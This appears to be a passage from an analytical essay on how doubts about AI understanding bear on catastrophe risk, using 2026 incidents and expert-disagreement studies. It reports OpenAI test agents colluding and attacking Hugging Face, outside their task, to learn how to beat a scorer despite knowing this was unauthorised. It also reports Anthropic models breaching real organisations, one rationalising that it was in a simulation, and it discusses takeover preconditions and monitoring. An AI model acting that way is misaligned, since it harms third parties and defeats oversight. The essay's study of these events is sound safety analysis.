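The CoinRun agent may have had the wrong goal, or it may have misunderstood what the coin was for. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in a program this simple. Agents based on language models write out much of their reasoning, which gives investigators a better chance of telling confusion from a wrong goal, although the written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading.

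### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to cooperate. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which was outside the test. To find out why, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Nearly all the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

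Many agents had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, which the test's designers estimate is true of 30% to 40% of its targets. The agents looked for a way to pass anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI models sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons: 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check the sorting in detail.

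The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI had not included such a check, and within hours the agents had found a way to cheat that would have earned a pass, so the attack was unnecessary even for their own purpose. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

The agents did not think the attack was allowed. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that their behaviour was unintended, and they found none that took the attack to be a legitimate part of the task. Some agents expressed ethical doubts, but these rarely stopped them. The false belief about the scorer explains why the agents thought they needed the attack, but not why they were willing to carry it out. The case therefore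 involved both poor understanding and a wrong goal, in that the agents put passing the test above limits they knew about.

Some agents gave up their remaining chance of passing so that others could learn from the result, so the wrong goal was not simply each agent's own score. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The evidence also does not point to hostility towards people. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer.

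The incident also shows how much the split between bias and variance depends on which agents are counted. Among 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. If joining is the error, the formula gives an error-incoherence below 10% for this group. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a few per cent of them joined, so error-incoherence across all of them would be above 90%. Neither figure is a proper measurement, because the agents had different tasks and influenced one another. That influence is itself a reason for concern, since agents that would have failed in different ways on their own ended up working in the same direction.

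Wijk and colleagues warn that they had to rely heavily on AI models to read the transcripts. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had described the agents too charitably.

### What Anthropic's models believed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner company had left them online.

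The models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 realised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and it carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.
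- An unnamed research model decided that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic says it found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The company has an interest in that conclusion, though it has asked METR for an independent review.

The research model's case fits Anthropic's explanation best. It did harm while it misunderstood its situation and stopped when it understood. Better understanding would have prevented the harm, as Mitchell would expect of a system whose common sense tempers how it pursues its task. Mythos 5 was also mistaken, but it had considered the truth and rejected it because of a poor argument that happened to let it continue. A person who did this would seem to be rationalising, although a single case cannot show whether the goal of finishing the task affected the model's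 judgement. Anthropic says Mythos 5 went to lengths that were not ideal, whatever it believed.

Opus 4.7's behaviour is the hardest to explain as mere confusion. Anthropic says the model continued after recognising a real system because it assumed the system was part of the challenge, but its more detailed account reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model apparently knew enough to stop but continued. Anthropic thinks the pattern across the three incidents is consistent with newer models behaving better, but rightly cautions that they are not a controlled comparison.

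### How sceptics read the incidents

In a PBS television interview, published as Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026), Marcus treated the OpenAI case as a failure of understanding. He said the agents are "fundamentally not actually that smart" and that nobody can simply tell them not to steal credentials and expect them to understand what that means. He was most alarmed by the lack of oversight. Because the agents had written that their actions were arguably unauthorised, he thought OpenAI should have had a system watching for such statements. He called for industry standards and criminal liability for companies that ignore those standards and cause harm.

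Marcus's evidence about monitoring doesn't fit well with his diagnosis. An agent that correctly describes an attack as unauthorised has understood at least the part of the rule that matters here. Marcus could reply that real comprehension includes treating the rule as a reason to stop, much as Mitchell makes values part of intelligence. The disagreement would then be partly about what "understanding" means, but the choice of definition can still mislead developers. If they think the problem is ignorance, they may try to give agents a more accurate picture of the world, which would have done little for agents that already knew their actions were unauthorised.

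LeCun's view that the agents did exactly what their operators asked is harder to defend. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its assigned target and warned that other approaches would fail. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* concedes that in some sense the AI was only doing what it was told, but still describes the incident as a misaligned AI going rogue. The later investigation strengthens that reading because it found that the agents broke both the task's stated limits and the unstated rule against attacking other companies.

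The incidents support Narayanan and Kapoor's case for restricting and monitoring AI agents. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests live could have prevented its three incidents or made them less likely. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expected companies to have good reasons to be careful, and two of the leading developers neglected basic precautions in tests of dangerous abilities.

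Mitchell wrote in June, before the attack, that language models have no desires of their own. Nothing in either report refutes this, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need such desires. They had an assigned task, a reason to think the attack would help them complete it, and too little regard for limits they were able to state.

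## How the doubts change a risk estimate, route by route

Doubts about machine understanding matter much more for some routes to catastrophe than for others. A system trying to take power from humanity would have to predict how people, companies and governments would react to it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a rough idea of how a scoring program worked, and faulty software in charge of a power grid could cause a disaster without predicting anything. How much the doubts change a total risk estimate therefore depends on how much of that total a person assigns to each route.

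### What a takeover requires of the machine

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists three properties that would make a system a serious candidate for taking power from people:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
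- Strategic awareness: its model is accurate enough to predict what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

Understanding matters to Carlsmith's argument mainly through strategic awareness. His rough test is whether the system could say, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. The system must also use that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo fails the test because it models only the Go board, and Carlsmith thought the self-driving cars of 2021 failed it too. A language model that could write a good essay about coups but didn't use that knowledge when choosing its own actions would also fail.

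This gives the sceptics a real argument, but strategic awareness is much narrower than general understanding. A system could misread clocks and recommend walking to the car wash to get a car washed, yet predict quite accurately what extra computing power would do for it. Most of the studies of brittleness are only indirect evidence about strategic awareness.

Some incidents from 2026 are more direct evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's strategic awareness with the simpler precondition that a system knows it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or in use. Anthropic's models differed on a similar point. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's system, while Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that the real internet was a simulation. A system that made Mythos 5's mistake during an attempted takeover might well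 expose itself.

Carlsmith's figures show roughly how much the doubts could matter. He put the chance that people could feasibly build systems with all three properties by 2070 at 65%. After allowing for five further steps, he arrived at about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by this route, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. Suppose a reader starts from the 5% but, because of the doubts, cuts the 65% to 40%. She also thinks it a third less likely that a system's attempts to gain power would grow until they disempowered everyone. Her estimate becomes 5% × 40/65 × 2/3, or about 2%.

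A takeover could also be unlikely for reasons unrelated to machine understanding. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines AI systems whose job is to make Walmart profitable. They forecast the market and plan well, but they never try to control everybody's brains to raise profits, because they have learned to behave like someone running a shop rather than to maximise profit by any means. Such systems could understand the world very well. If Grace is right, useful AI may be less single-minded than Carlsmith's argument requires, and a person who believes this could think machines understand a great deal and still give a low estimate of takeover risk.

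### When people supply what the machine lacks

In cases of misuse, a person can supply the planning and strategic awareness by choosing the target, deciding when to act and stepping in when something unexpected happens. The machine then needs only advanced capability. The people who released Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had a model of international politics that the worm itself lacked.

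A defender of Carlsmith could correctly reply that the person and the machine together still have all three properties, and Carlsmith says he is examining only one kind of worry about AI. But this doesn't help the sceptic, because a machine's failure to understand the world offers little protection if the person directing it understands the world well enough. Misuse may also become possible sooner than takeover, since it doesn't require systems that can plan and act alone.

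Brittleness still gives some protection against misuse. Someone without training in biology may not notice that a model's recipe for a pathogen is faulty. One person can also direct only a limited number of copies of a program, and conspirators who have to discuss each step leave more evidence for the police. These obstacles are much weaker for a government or a well-funded group with its own experts.

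Institutional failure requires even less of the machine. At Knight Capital, speed, authority and a fault in ordinary software were enough to cause it. Brittleness should slow a gradual loss of human influence somewhat, but that route doesn't require the systems to plan anything either.

### A worked estimate

The following example is illustrative, and all its starting figures are invented. Two people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. One worries mostly about takeover and the other mostly about accidents. Each figure already combines the chance that the necessary capability arrives with the conditional risk. Both people then become convinced that AI systems will go on lacking robust understanding for a long time, and they multiply their figure for each route as follows:

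- Takeover by 0.4, as in the calculation from Carlsmith's figures.
- Misuse by 0.7, because some users will fail to catch the machine's mistakes.
- Accident by 1.5. They expect serious errors to be twice as likely in any critical task, but they also expect people to hand over a quarter fewer such tasks, and 2 × 0.75 is 1.5.
- Gradual loss of influence by 0.9, because institutions will need people a little longer.

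| Route | Multiplier | Takeover-focused estimate, before | After | Accident-focused estimate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.4 | 4% | 1.6% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Misuse | 0.7 | 2% | 1.4% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Accident | 1.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 4% | 6.0% |
| Gradual loss of influence | 0.9 | 2% | 1.8% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Total | | 9% | 6.3% | 8% | 8.9% |

Adding the routes' probabilities assumes that no two routes could both happen. If the routes were independent instead, the total would be 8.7% rather than 9%, a difference too small to matter here.

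The two people accept the same doubt and the same multipliers, but one person's total falls by almost a third and the other's rises by about a tenth. They could argue about brittleness without noticing that they disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe.

Only a large change in the inputs would reverse the direction of the takeover-focused estimate. With the other figures unchanged, the accident figure would have to start at 6.4% instead of 1%, or its multiplier would have to be 4.2 instead of 1.5. A much smaller change would reverse the accident-focused estimate, which rises if the accident multiplier is above about 1.28 and falls if it is below that.

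The accident multiplier is also the hardest to judge, because it depends on whether the people who deploy AI share the doubts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies and regulators to keep unreliable systems away from critical work. If serious errors were twice as likely but people handed over 60% fewer critical tasks, the multiplier would be 0.8, and the accident-focused total would fall to 6.1%. But if everyone except a few researchers trusted the machines despite their poor understanding, people would hand over as many tasks as before, the multiplier would be 2, and the total would rise to 10.9%.

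### Partial belief and counting evidence twice

Few people are certain that AI will go on lacking robust understanding. If the takeover-focused person thinks there is a 50% chance of it, she should average the two totals:

0.5 × 6.3% + 0.5 × 9% = 7.65%

This is correct only if 9% is her estimate assuming the doubt is mistaken. Most people's estimates don't make that assumption. Someone who has followed AI for years has already seen chatbots make foolish mistakes, and her 9% probably takes them into account. If she then reads a paper about such mistakes and multiplies by the full set of figures, she counts the same evidence twice.

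Suppose her 9% already reflects a 50% belief in the doubt. If the doubt, when right, again reduces her total to 0.7 times what it would otherwise be, her estimate must be about 10.6% if the doubt is mistaken and 7.4% if it is right, because those average 9%. A new study that raised her belief from 50% to 70% would change her mind only a little, so it should lower her estimate only to about 8.4%.

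The same caution applies to several studies of the same weakness. Experiments with kiwis, car washes and slotted spoons all suggest that irrelevant details mislead language models. Someone convinced of this by the first experiment should change her estimate much less after the third. Nor should anyone further reduce a sceptical forecaster's low figure because AI is brittle, since the forecaster very likely considered that.

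### Extinction alone

An accident could kill millions of people and still be very unlikely to kill everyone. As Carlsmith explains, a system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people try to stop it. Mitchell's argument from resilience also applies.

To repeat the exercise for extinction, suppose it would result from half of all takeovers, a tenth of catastrophes from misuse, a fiftieth of those from accidents and a quarter of those from gradual loss of influence. These fractions are also invented, and the multipliers stay the same.

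| Route | Fraction ending in extinction | Takeover-focused estimate, before | After | Accident-focused estimate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 1/2 | 2% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Misuse | 1/10 | 0.2% | 0.14% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Accident | 1/50 | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| Gradual loss of influence | 1/4 | 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Total | | 2.72% | 1.42% | 1.18% | 0.84% |

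The takeover-focused estimate now falls by 48%, compared with 30% for catastrophes in general. The accident-focused estimate falls by 29%, although the same doubt raised that person's estimate of catastrophe. She can believe without contradiction that poor understanding makes AI more likely to cause a disaster but less likely to wipe out humanity.

The sceptics' inference is strongest for extinction. It is somewhat weaker for existential risk as a whole, because gradual disempowerment could be existential without killing anyone. If every gradual loss of influence counted as existential, the takeover-focused estimate would fall by 34% instead of 48%.

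Real forecasts give similar results. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 study from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for their chances of extinction by 2100 through different causes. The medians were:

| Cause of extinction | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes it on purpose | 12% | 0.02% |
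| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People misuse AI | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Multiplying these by 0.4, 1.5 and 0.7 would lower the concerned group's total by 38% and the sceptics' by 27%. The calculation is rough, since medians from separate questions need not add up and "unintentionally" may cover more than the accidents in the worked estimate. Even after a 38% reduction, the concerned group's total would still be more than 100 times the sceptics', so most of the difference between the two groups must come from something other than brittleness.

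### Six researchers on understanding and on risk

Among well-known researchers, those who think AI understands the world are not consistently the ones who fear it. This suggests that doubts about understanding are not the main reason for low estimates of risk.

In June 2023 Geoffrey Hinton discussed catastrophic AI risk with Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and prominent critic of warnings about it. Ng then posted the points they agreed on, including that AI models understand the world. They hoped that settling such technical questions would help scientists reach a consensus on risk, but the two of them still disagreed about it. Hinton said in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. Ng had written shortly before their conversation that AI would be part of the solution to existential threats such as pandemics and asteroids,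 and that people should develop it faster.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, resembles Ng in this respect. In an essay on language models, he argued that statistics can amount to understanding in any testable sense. "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk", which he co-wrote for the magazine Noema in 2023, argued that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely and that talk of it distracts from harms already under way.

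LeCun and Mitchell doubt that language models understand the world, and play down the danger of extinction. Marcus shares their doubt but is alarmed.

| | Plays down the danger | Warns of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks AI models understand the world, at least to some extent | Ng, Agüera y Arcas | Hinton |
| Thinks AI models lack robust understanding | LeCun, Mitchell | Marcus |

Some of these placements are approximate. Mitchell now accepts that language models may contain some kind of world model. LeCun thinks language models would be unsafe if anyone could scale them up to human level. Marcus would move to the left-hand column if the question were only about extinction. Byrnes could then replace him, since he shares the doubts about language models and does fear extinction.

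These six people show that every combination of views on understanding and risk exists among people who know the field well. Ng and Hinton are the clearest example. They gave the same answer about understanding at the same time, so their disagreement about risk must come from something else. Because the six were chosen for being well known, they can't show how common each combination is.

### What divides experts on risk

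In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied why guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast disagree about AI. They used AI models to break down what the guests said into premises and compare optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. On existential risk, they found 7,526 pairs of conclusions that contradicted each other.

The researchers then sorted the two sides' most basic disagreements by the kind of premise in dispute. Claims about causes made up 40% of these disagreements, compared with the 29% expected if the two sides disagreed about every kind of premise equally often. Forecasts made up 26%, compared with an expected 11%. Claims about present facts were 19%, about half the expected 39%.

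The sceptics' argument contains all three kinds of premise: a claim about present facts (current systems lack robust understanding), a claim about causes (a catastrophe requires such understanding) and a forecast (nobody is close to supplying it). The podcast results suggest that more evidence that current systems are brittle would resolve less of the dispute than evidence about the other two premises. This inference is tentative because Koçak and colleagues sorted premises by type, not by whether they concerned understanding. Podcast guests are also not a representative sample of experts, and AI models did most of the analysis, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments.

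One of their examples compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The two agreed about the current state of the technology. LeCun's reasons for optimism were that capable AI will arrive gradually, that countermeasures have always followed technical breakthroughs, and that people will have AI assistants to block manipulative messages as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy replied, in effect, that nobody can develop countermeasures after an extinction. None of these arguments depends on whether AI understands anything.

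Rosenberg and colleagues' study had an advantage over the podcast study because its participants argued with one another directly. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and two experts in relevant fields. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the experts who made up the concerned group. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the two groups read, debated and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. At the start, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% in the concerned group. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

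The two groups hardly differed about whether capable AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing the final estimates by these figures gives the risk if it arrives, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. On this definition of capable AI, almost all of the gap between the final estimates therefore comes from disagreement about how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe.

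The groups disagreed about timing beyond that threshold. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people. Two said in interviews that they expected only limited gains from text, and that they would change their views on AI's progress if it could learn from sensory data much as humans do. These remarks are the closest thing in the study to doubts about understanding, and they concern how fast AI will improve.

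The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would acquire goals that gave them a reason to kill everyone, how hard that would be to do, and how well society would respond. A more general difference in outlook underlay these disagreements. In one recorded call, a sceptic the researchers call Blake admitted he did not know whether anyone would invent adequate safeguards in time. He still put the risk at about one in a thousand, apparently because a complicated world could turn out in countless ways nobody had thought of. His opponent asked why humans should be fine in nearly all of them.

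The question that would have brought the two groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely, and the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. None of the researchers' questions was about whether AI understands the world.

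The groups were small, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed, so the results are weak evidence about experts in general. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader group. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 9% were safety researchers. The response rate was only 10%, and people who already had strong opinions about AI safety may well have been more likely to reply.

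Field asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters of belief. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risk seriously. So the beliefs that went with views on risk were mostly about agency and control. A person could see AI as either a tool or an agent, whether they think it understands a great deal or very little.

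He suggests that many sceptics are unfamiliar with research on AI safety. Respondents who knew less about instrumental convergence, the idea that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals, were more likely to consider the risks overstated. But the correlation was only 0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. People may also avoid reading about a danger because they already think it is exaggerated.

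None of the nine statements was about understanding. The closest was "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", where ML is machine learning and AGI means AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Only 27% agreed. Safety researchers were more likely to agree than academics or people in industry, which is some evidence that people who doubt present methods tend to be less concerned, but the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

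Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them thought researchers should be concerned without agreeing that existing methods can produce AGI. But agreeing that researchers should be concerned is a low bar. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth must have thought the risks were overstated but still worth researchers' concern.

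Researchers could measure the connection directly by adapting Rosenberg and colleagues' method. They would ask people to estimate the chance of catastrophe by each route twice, once assuming that by 2030 AI systems cope well with unfamiliar situations, and once assuming that they still fail in them as often as they do now. Dividing one answer by the other would give each person's multiplier for that route, whereas the multipliers in the worked estimate were invented.
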